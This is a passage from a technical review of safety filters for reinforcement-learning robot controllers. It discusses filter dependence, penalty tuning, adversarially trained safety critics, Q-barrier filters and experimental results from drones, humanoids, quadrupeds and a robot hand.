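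*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) found this difference in controllers trained to balance a pendulum. Controllers trained with PPO on corrected actions scored an average of 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it. PPO controllers trained with every other method averaged about 988 in both cases. SAC learned equally well from corrected actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise recommends corrected actions only for off-policy algorithms. The penalty worked best in its experiments, but the paper warns that the penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, or may fail because the controller exploits the reward.

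Hamilton and colleagues also describe a method that records the corrected action with its real result and the proposed action with a simulated result. The controller could then learn what an unsafe action leads to without the robot carrying it out. They left testing the method to future work.

### 880 controllers with and without their filters

Hamilton and colleagues ran what is still an unusually thorough test of filter dependence, with pendulum balancing as one of three tasks. They trained 880 controllers, using ten random seeds, which fix the initial weights and the chance events during training, for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and recording method. They then tested each controller 100 times, both with a filter and without one.

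In the second task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls with distance, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m, much as the wall robot's does. Hamilton and colleagues used two Simplex filters, which switch to a fallback controller, and two barrier filters. One filter of each kind used a safe set defined in advance, and the other simulated an escape route. The table shows the share of successful dockings for controllers trained with PPO in a two-dimensional version of the task:

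| Filter in training | No penalty, filter on | No penalty, filter off | Penalty, filter on | Penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, set defined in advance | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Simplex, simulated escape | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Barrier, set defined in advance | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Barrier, simulated escape | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

When trained without a penalty, three of the four groups of controllers lost most of their success once the filter was off. The first group did not, but success only required docking gently. Without the filter, its controllers still broke the speed limits in about 67% of time steps, compared with 84% to 93% for the other three groups. All four groups therefore depended on their filters for safety.

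The penalty reduced the first group's violations to 0.2% of time steps, but in the other three groups violations still took up 36% to 43%. One reason may be that the penalty was only 0.001 per intervention, so 200 interventions lowered the reward by 0.2, while docking raised it by 1. Controllers that had trained with the barrier filters and the penalty still needed about 200 interventions per run. Hamilton and colleagues point out that a Simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the controller explore more on its own, while a barrier filter steers it away from the edge of the safe set earlier.

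Chance also had a large effect on the results. Within the dependent groups, some of the ten controllers could dock without the filter and others could not, as we would expect if training leaves the actions proposed under the filter partly to chance. Even controllers trained with no filter, only a penalty for violations, had average success rates that ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across the four sets of experiments. Small differences between the rows of the table therefore mean little. The large drops are more reliable because they come from testing the same controllers with the filter on and off.

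The pendulum controllers showed no such loss when they had trained on their own proposals; they scored the same with and without the filter, which never intervened after PPO training. The filter's rule was to keep the pendulum within 1 radian (57°) of upright, and the task reward already favoured keeping it upright, so a controller that learned the task also learned to be safe. In docking, the task and the safety rule conflict because the spacecraft can reach its target sooner by breaking the speed limit. Controllers are probably most likely to depend on the filter when the task rewards actions that the filter blocks.

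In the third task, docking in three dimensions, the same small penalty was enough for the Simplex filter with a simulated escape, and success rates were 89% with the filter and 92% without it. However, an overcautious filter can make a task impossible to learn. The barrier filter with a simulated escape intervened at every time step, and almost no run succeeded. Even controllers trained without a filter, which docked in 80% of runs, docked in only 3% once this filter was on.

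Hamilton and colleagues found dependence to be more common with PPO than with SAC. That comparison is weak because SAC controllers hardly ever docked under any condition, so their success rate had little room to fall. The evidence is better that penalizing violations, with no filter in training, was among the most reliable methods throughout. Developers may not need a filter to train a safe controller in simulation, where collisions do no damage, but they do need one if the robot learns in the real world.

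### How large should the penalty be?

*Safety Filtering While Training* varied the penalty over a much wider range. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so it could not follow the path exactly and also stay safe. The filter was a predictive one. The score measures only how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
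|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

In the first row, a controller trained without the filter lost 22 points when the filter was added, which is the opposite problem to filter dependence. A controller trained with the filter on and a small penalty did better under the filter but performed very poorly without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence but lost about three points, and a weight of 100 made the controller more cautious than necessary.

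No controller broke the limits with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, although larger penalties made this rarer. The equal scores at weights of 10 and 100 therefore do not mean that these controllers could fly safely without the filter.

A penalty is useful even if the filter stays on, because it discourages chattering, in which the controller keeps attempting a forbidden action and the filter stops it each time. A measure of how abruptly the motor commands changed fell from 16.4 for the controller in the first row to 3.8 with a penalty weight of 10.

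The filter made each training step about five times slower in simulation. But with all the changes to training, including starting every run from a state the filter could keep safe, the controller reached a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with standard training. Needing fewer steps matters most where each step takes a lot of time or resources, as on a real robot.

In real drone flights, the filtered controller with a penalty weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for standard training. But a controller trained without the filter, using only a penalty for violations, scored 312. Most of the gain could therefore come from penalising unsafe behaviour in some form, as Hamilton and colleagues' results also suggest. All of these controllers were trained with randomised physics and noisy observations, so the flights do not measure how much the randomisation contributed.

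### A reward for safe proposals

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL to produce controllers that can do without a filter in use. During training, a barrier filter corrects each action with the closed-form formula, and an extra reward favours proposals that need no correction. In the notation of the barrier condition, with $u_{\text{nom}}$ for the proposed action and $u^*$ for the corrected one, the extra reward is

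$$r_{\text{CBF}} = \min\big(0,\; a^\top u_{\text{nom}} + b\big) \;+\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{nom}} - u^*\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

The first term is zero for a safe proposal and becomes more negative the further the proposal violates the condition. The exponential part is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. If the wall robot proposes 1.0 m/s where 0.7 m/s is allowed, the first term is −0.3. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the rest adds another −0.3. (A version of the paper prints max instead of min, which would ignore violations and reward the robot for backing away from obstacles. The form above fits Yang and colleagues' description of the term as a penalty.)

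They first tested the method on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with all positions chosen at random. They trained four controllers, with the filter, the safety reward, both or neither, and tested them in 1,000 new environments:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
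| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the filter was removed, the controller trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained with no protection. The unprotected controller had collided with obstacles during training and been penalized for it, while the filter had kept the other from learning to avoid them.

The safety reward accounts for almost all of the improvement in the last column. Adding the filter raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 1,000 tests. During training, though, the filter prevented collisions and helped the controller learn faster.

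Yang and colleagues then added domain randomisation, changing the robot's velocity at each step by a random amount, typically 20% of its top speed. This widened the gap between the methods. The controller trained with both the filter and the safety reward still succeeded in 99.0% of tests with the filter on and 91.7% with it off. The controller trained with only the safety reward fell to 87.6% without the filter. This gap of about four points is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test environments, so training with the filter may help a controller learn to cope with disturbances. But they did not report the spread between random seeds, which was large in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments.

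The disturbance affected only the robot's motion. The controller and the filter still received the true positions, so the test does not show how they perform together when there is sensor error.

### From the point robot to a humanoid

Yang and colleagues also trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in randomised simulations and then ran the robot without a filter or further training. The controller set the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times a second.

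In the first task, the robot had to walk past obstacles even when an operator's command would have steered it into them. The training filter limited the body's horizontal speed toward the nearest obstacle. On the real robot, a depth camera located the obstacles, and the controller itself adjusted the robot's speed to avoid them.

The second task was climbing stairs. A robot often trips because its toe hits the front of the next step, so the barrier was the horizontal distance between the moving foot and that surface. The real robot climbed stairs indoors and outdoors, including steps 30 cm high on which a controller trained without the barrier method stumbled. The filter may not account for all of the improvement, since Yang and colleagues also changed the rewards for lifting the foot and added a penalty for the force on it. The tests show that the method can work on the real robot, but the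 paper gives no success rates for them, so we can't tell how often it fails.

### Can a controller absorb its filter?

Yang and colleagues conclude that their controllers "internalize safety" and can work without a runtime filter. In the point-robot tests, removing the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 trips. The controllers in *Intervention-Robust VLA* also still had collisions once the filter was off. Removing the filter also removes the certificate, because no proof covers the network's behavior in states it has not encountered.

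The remaining failures may be hard to train away. While the filter is on, the controller never leaves the safe set, so it never practises returning to it. If it makes an error without the filter, it can enter states it did not encounter in training. Developers could switch the filter off in some simulated runs so that the controller practises recovering, but it would then have collisions during training.

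One of the two reasons Yang and colleagues give for removing the filter from a humanoid is limited computing power. This is a strong argument against filters that solve a large optimisation problem at every step, but a weak one against their own, which needs only a short formula.

Their second reason is that a humanoid's state estimates are noisy. A wrong estimate makes a filter enforce the wrong limit, but it has the same effect on a controller that has learned the same rule. If the sensor reads 0.2 m too long, the wall robot stops 0.1 m from the wall in both cases. The learned controller has an advantage only if its training included sensor errors. It can then learn to slow down earlier or, like the humanoid's controller, use several past observations to smooth out random noise. A filter can also allow for the error if engineers know a bound on it.

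The stairs provide a better argument for removing the filter. The real robot could sense only its own joints and movements, so a runtime filter could not have calculated the distance to the next step. That distance was available in simulation, so training with the filter could give the controller behavior that the filter could not have enforced on the real robot.

### When the filter has nothing left to do

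Interventions often become rarer during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a drifting car's filter changed the controller's steering plans heavily at first and much less later. The absence of interventions does not by itself show that the filter is no longer needed.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that choose both an action and how long to hold it before the next update, since fewer updates reduce communication. If a short prediction looks unsafe, the filter switches to a standard fallback controller and the shortest holding time. On a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the filter never intervened in the reported tests of the trained controller, even when the drone's mass was 30% higher or lower than in training. But the fallback controller was itself unstable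 at the shortest holding time, and in the linear model of the drone, some errors would have grown by about 19% per update. The lack of interventions was good evidence about the trained controller in those tests, but the filter could not be relied on outside them.

Haroon and colleagues also tested what the filter adds to learning. When they disabled the filter and its penalty on three simpler systems, the controllers could hold their actions for much less time. With a pole balanced on a cart, the average holding time fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds. When they replaced the filter with an adjustable penalty for predicted violations, holding times were 21% to 52% shorter than with the filter, and in the worst case over a third of the steps broke the safety limit. With the 12-variable drone, however, the penalty alone worked as well as the filter.

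These results support training with a filter more strongly than those of Hamilton and colleagues. The algorithm results also differ, since PPO did poorly here and SAC did well. The penalties may explain part of this difference. Haroon and colleagues subtracted 100 from the reward for each intervention, and suggest that off-policy algorithms such as SAC learn more easily from such large, rare penalties because they can reuse past data.

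The pole-and-cart test also shows that domain randomisation can reduce how often the filter has to intervene. When the mass was 30% lower than in training, the filter had to intervene in 14% of steps, and the average holding time fell by 37%. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity with almost no loss of normal performance. The controller had learned to handle changes that the filter would otherwise have had to correct, and the filter remained in place for changes outside that range.

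## Filters that are themselves trained, including against an adversary

In most of the experiments so far, engineers designed the filter's barrier by hand, but this is often impossible for a robot with dozens of state variables. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit of exact numerical methods at five or six variables. Developers can instead train the filter in simulation, where one network learns to keep the robot safe and another learns to make it fail.

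### The safety game

To cover disturbances, the equation for the Hamilton-Jacobi value $V$, the smallest safety margin ahead of the robot, needs an opponent:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\, V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

As before, $\ell(x)$ is the present margin and $u$ is the robot's action. The disturbance $w$ may be a push, a gust or a modelling error, within fixed limits. The robot picks $u$ to maximize the future margin, and an adversary that sees $u$ picks $w$ to minimize it. The states with $V \ge 0$ are those from which the robot can stay safe against every permitted disturbance.

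Suppose something can push the heavier wall robot towards the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.1 m/s². Its brakes can slow it at 0.5 m/s², so in the worst case it slows at only 0.4 m/s². At 1.0 m from the wall, its highest safe speed drops from about 0.84 to 0.75 m/s.

A filter has to judge actions as well as states, so it uses a second function:

$$Q(x,u,w) = \min\big\{\, \ell(x),\; V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \big\}$$

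This is the smallest margin that will occur if the robot takes action $u$ now, the disturbance responds with $w$, and both act optimally afterwards.

### Training the players

ISAACS, a 2023 method by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, has neural networks learn this game in a simulator. A safety critic estimates $Q$, while a controller and a disturbance play against each other. Later versions repeat much the same steps:

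1. In state $x$, the controller picks $u$ and the disturbance picks $w$. The simulator returns the next state $x'$.
2. The training algorithm moves the critic's estimate of $Q(x,u,w)$ towards the target $(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x') + \gamma\min\{\ell(x'),\, Q(x',u',w')\}$, where $u'$ and $w'$ are the players' next choices.
3. It adjusts the controller to raise the critic's estimate and the disturbance to lower it.

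This critic tracks the smallest future safety margin, whereas an ordinary critic adds up future rewards. Setting the constant $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes the repeated updates converge. The players compete only over safety, and the trained controller becomes the filter's fallback. Pinto and colleagues used a similar contest over reward to train task controllers.

Training may never converge, because the controller and the disturbance keep adapting to each other. Wang and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. The disturbance learns faster, so it stays close to the best response to the current controller, and each update of the critic accounts for how the controller and disturbance will both respond to that update. They prove that training then converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. They do not prove that training will start close enough, or that the robot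 is safe at that equilibrium.

The measured benefit of MAGICS over ordinary adversarial training depends on the learning algorithm. In a pendulum game, the MAGICS controller trained with A2C won 67% to 79% of games against three kinds of adversary, compared with 53% to 60% for ordinary adversarial training. With SAC, which the robot-safety version uses, the ranges were nearly the same, at 63% to 81% and 60% to 80%. On a real four-legged robot, the MAGICS controller withstood a person's tugs from several angles, while the comparison controller failed under weaker tugs.

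### Screening actions at runtime

The simplest way to use the critic is as a switch. The proposed action passes if its worst-case value, $\min_w Q(x,u,w)$, is at least zero, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, propose a smoother rule, the robust Q-barrier. In its simplest form, the filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

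$$\min_{w} Q(x,u,w) \;\ge\; \beta\, V(x), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and a current value of 0.20 m, the action must keep a worst-case margin of at least 0.18 m. Inside the safe set at least one action always qualifies, because the ideal fallback action keeps a worst-case margin of $V(x)$. The filter uses only the outputs of trained networks, so it doesn't need the robot's equations of motion as an ordinary barrier filter does.

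Searching for the worst $w$ at every step would be slow, so a disturbance network supplies it. A network trained only against the fallback may not produce the worst $w$ for other actions. Oh and colleagues therefore trained another disturbance network against many controllers saved during several training runs.

They tested both filters on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The disturbance could push its body with up to 50 newtons at any point and in any direction. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time without a filter, 38% with the switch and 100% with the Q-barrier. The switch intervenes only at the last moment, when a small error by the critic can make the robot fall. It also alternated so often between the two controllers that the robot hardly moved forward.

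The gap may overstate the advantage, because the same network pushed the robot in the test and predicted the pushes for the Q-barrier. A different adversary might have exposed weaknesses that this one did not. Even with a different adversary, 50 safe trials would be compatible with a failure rate of several per cent.

### A touchdown game between robots

Wu and colleagues combined these methods in S2C (Safety to Competence), published in September 2026. It trains robots for contests in two stages:

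1. MAGICS trains a fallback controller, a worst-case opponent and a critic for each player, with safety as the only aim.
2. The task controllers learn by playing each other, with a robust Q-barrier filter checking every action. They receive no description of the filter and no penalty for interventions. With a probability of 35%, a player faces an older saved controller, so that it does not specialise against its current opponent.

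The same filters stay on in use. If a filter finds no action that the critic accepts, the fallback takes over.

In the simulated game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot moving faster towards the other is at fault.

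Wu and colleagues compared S2C with eight baselines. Four controllers had to learn the task and safety together: one training method ended the run at each violation, one subtracted a penalty, and two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, limited the expected number of violations. The other four baselines were the same controllers with S2C's filter added after training. The table gives averages over five training runs per method:

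| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, with filter | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| S2C | not tested | 76.5% | not tested | 90.0% |

Adding the filter made every baseline safer but hardly changed how often it won. S2C was about as safe as the safest filtered baseline and won far more often, so its advantage comes mainly from learning to play with the filter on. In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, S2C won 77.5% of games, while adding the filter after training cut the win rates of three of the four baselines by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues did not test S2C with its filter off, so they did not measure how much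 it depends on the filter.

The tournament also gave an estimate of exploitability, which is how much a player can lose to an opponent that targets its weaknesses. The strongest opponent had a net win rate (wins minus losses, divided by games) of 0.11 against S2C and 0.54 to 0.75 against the baselines. These figures are lower limits, because nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat S2C.

On real hardware, the robot played attacker and defender against a person, with ten trials per role. All five controllers had trained with the same domain randomisation:

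| Training method | Touchdowns as attacker | Safe as attacker | Line held as defender | Safe as defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Run ends at violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

With ten trials, the lead over the second row could be due to chance. But the person ran faster against S2C in both roles, which suggests that S2C faced a harder test. CPO was perfectly safe as a defender because it wandered across the field without challenging the attacker. The hardware tests did not include the baselines with added filters, so they do not separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training with it.

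### Why a perfect filter loses no safe strategy

Wu and colleagues also prove that filtering need not make a player easier to exploit. The theorem has four premises:

1. The game starts in a state from which each robot can avoid failure whatever the other does.
2. Every violation has exactly one culprit, so one player's gain is always the other's loss.
3. Both filters are perfect. They pass every safe action unchanged and replace every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the robot in its largest safe set, whatever the opponent does.
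4. The two controllers are in equilibrium in the filtered game, so neither player could do better by changing its controller alone.

The filtered behaviour is therefore also an equilibrium of the original game, provided both players use only safe actions. No opponent that plays safely can exploit either player.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could do better by switching to another safe strategy. A perfect filter would pass every action of that strategy unchanged, so the player could use it in the filtered game and gain just as much. Then the controllers would not be in equilibrium, which contradicts the fourth premise.

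This extends the earlier result by Oh and colleagues for a single robot, where the solution is an optimal controller rather than an equilibrium. They proved that the best controller in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe controller, and that a learning algorithm that converges in such environments without a filter still converges with one. Their proof assumes that the robot starts in the safe set and that the environment's rules stay fixed.

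### What an imperfect filter loses

A learned critic makes two kinds of mistakes. If it accepts an unsafe action, the robot can fail, and S2C's robots broke a safety rule in 10% of games. If it rejects a safe action, the proof no longer holds, because the better strategy might depend on the blocked action. Suppose a learned filter limits the heavier wall robot to 0.6 m/s when 0.75 m/s is safe. The robot then can't use any strategy that needs 0.7 m/s, and an opponent could exploit this. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters to future research.

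Even a perfect filter fails if it receives the wrong state, as the wall robot's barrier filter did when its sensor reported too long a distance. In these games, the disturbance pushes the robot but does not falsify its sensor readings. S2C's hardware tests mostly avoided this problem because base stations at the corners of the field tracked both the robot and the person.

The search for a nearby safe action can make the critic's mistakes worse. If the proposed action is unsafe, the closest action the critic accepts may be one it wrongly accepted. The critic is also a neural network, so small changes in its input may cause errors, just as they do in a controller.

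### Noticing danger and finding a safe action

A critic may detect that the robot is in danger without being able to identify which action would help. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this with VLAs in simulation. A VLA's output is partly random, so a filter can draw 16 candidate chunks of actions and choose a safe one. Violations included knocking other objects out of place, pressing too hard and tilting a carried object.

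Bolla first used an exact copy of the simulator to predict the outcome of each of the 16 candidates. If all were unsafe, the filter also tried two simple fallback motions that lifted the arm. On one set of tasks, the share of safe episodes for π0.5 rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

Bolla then trained critics to replace the simulator. Each critic's score is the probability that it rates a random unsafe candidate action as more dangerous than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. When candidates from all situations were pooled, the critics scored up to 0.864. But a critic that was not given the candidate actions also scored 0.864, so a high score only showed that the critic recognised dangerous situations. When the candidates compared were for the same situation, the critics scored 0.551 to 0.560.

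Choosing an action also requires a more accurate state estimate than recognising danger does. With a median error of 2.35 mm in the objects' positions, the exact simulator still scored 0.95 at recognising danger, but it picked a safe candidate only 61% of the time, down from 100%. This comparison covers few decisions. When the filter controlled the arm, an error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. The median can also hide rare large errors. A program that estimated positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for objects the arm was not handling, but using its estimates removed more of the safety gain than random error of about the same size.

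A Q-barrier has to compare actions in the same state, and Bolla's critics did this badly. The good results with the four-legged robot are consistent with this finding, because the critics were trained on different data. Oh and colleagues trained their critic on a game in which both players tried many actions. Bolla's critics learned from the candidates of one VLA, and only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe candidates. Developers should therefore test a critic on actions from the same state, as Bolla recommends, as well as on its overall ability to recognise danger.

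A good fallback makes it easier to choose a safe action. In 43% of the situations where π0.5's first candidate was unsafe, all 64 candidates that Bolla drew were unsafe too. A filter that tried only the two lifting motions came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety on one set of tasks and 3.5 on the other. It still relied on the exact simulator to check that lifting would help. That simulator took several seconds for a difficult decision, while the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

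### Shields built from attacks on a finished controller

Developers can also train a filter around a controller whose weights no longer change. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, did so without access to the controller's internals:

1. A search program looks for small changes to the robot's state, such as a bump or turbulence might cause, after which the controller fails.
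2. A detector learns to distinguish the resulting unsafe states from safe ones.
3. A fallback controller learns to return the robot to states that the detector considers safe.

At runtime, the fallback acts whenever the detector detects danger. Xiong and colleagues tested 20 controllers in simulation, including an F-16 and several walking robots. For the F-16, random changes caused failures in 0.01% of runs, while changes found by search caused failures in 2.6%. The shields prevented 82.6% to 100% of the failures, and rewards changed by only about 6% on average.

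A new search aimed at the shielded controller is a harder test. For the humanoid, the shield had stopped 91.9% of attacks on the original controller, but the new search found only 23% fewer unsafe states than before. The detector was trained on attacks against the unshielded controller, so it could miss weaknesses in the shield. In the safety game, by contrast, the adversary keeps adapting as the fallback improves. Xiong and colleagues give no guarantee, partly because their search may miss attacks and partly because no controller can recover from some states.

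### Small corrections to a robot hand

In October 2026, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, fitted a filter to a controller for a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand turns and shifts an object between its fingers to reach a series of target positions, and it must not drop the object. The filter is residual, meaning that it adds a correction $\delta$ to each action of the frozen controller. For every time step before a drop, it earns the reward

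$$r = \frac{1}{1 + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}$$

The weight $c$ sets how much a correction reduces the reward. With $c = 0.5$, changing every joint's command by a tenth of its limit reduces the reward by 0.5%, while changing all of them by the full limit reduces it by a third. $c$ varies during training and is an input to the filter, so operators can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it. Training the filter takes about four hours, compared with 28 or more for a new controller.

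This filter is trained without an adversary, although training includes random friction and pushes on the object. It learns with the controller in the loop, so it loses reward if a correction leads the controller into a state where it drops the object. It loses no reward if the controller misses its target without dropping the object.

The real hand attempted 1,200 targets in each of four arrangements, with four objects and $c = 0.5$:

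| Source of the object's position | Drops, no filter | Drops, with filter | Targets reached, no filter | Targets reached, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 16 | 4 | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Depth camera on the wrist | 88 | 46 | 71.8% | 66.7% |

With the camera, most of the remaining drops involved a wineglass, which fell 51 times without the filter and 40 times with it. For the other three objects, the filter reduced drops from 37 to 6. The camera's estimate of the wineglass's position was sometimes far off, and the controller and the filter both relied on that camera.

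In simulation with a rubber duck, Chuang and colleagues compared the residual filter with two that use a learned reachability critic. The residual filter cut drops from 9.1% to 4.5% of targets and still reached 91.3% of them. A filter with a rule like the Q-barrier's, but no adversary, dropped the duck on 4.8% of targets and reached only 82.0%. The other, a switch, dropped it on 8.2% and reached 79.3%. Chuang and colleagues noted that an object in an apparently firm grasp can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A filter that acts only when its critic predicts a drop may therefore act too late, while the residual filter slightly corrects nearly every action.

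Outside its training conditions, the filter had mixed results. While the arm swung quickly, the hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without it. However, the filter sometimes stopped a light bulb that the hand was supposed to keep turning. When the hand had to pick up a rubber duck and set it upright, it succeeded in three of ten trials with the filter, down from seven without it. Developers also have to train a new filter for each controller and object.

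### What can replace the certificate?

Learned filters can protect robots far too complex for exact calculation, but their proofs apply to the exact solution of the game against the adversary, which the trained networks only approximate. The filter in *LEAP-CBF* (2026), for example, estimates how much effort a disturbance would need to make the robot fail. The paper states that its guarantees hold for the exact value of that effort, not for the critic trained to estimate it.

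Checking the networks after training can recover some of the certainty. Oh and colleagues suggest calibrating them by conformal prediction or simulating the learned fallback before accepting each action. In their 2025 experiments with a simulated car learning two tasks, a filter that relied on its critic let some violations through. A filter that instead simulated the fallback until the car stood still had none in any of the five training runs per task. It used an exact model of the car, which a real robot would not have.

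*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) instead verifies the network itself. Its verified filter prevented collisions in five test runs of a small race car, with random obstacles and disturbances, and then ran on a real car on an unfamiliar track. Because the car responds to commands with a delay, the filter checks the state the car will have reached when the command takes effect. A small car is much simpler than a walking robot or a hand with 16 joints, and most learned filters for those robots still rely on tests instead of proofs.
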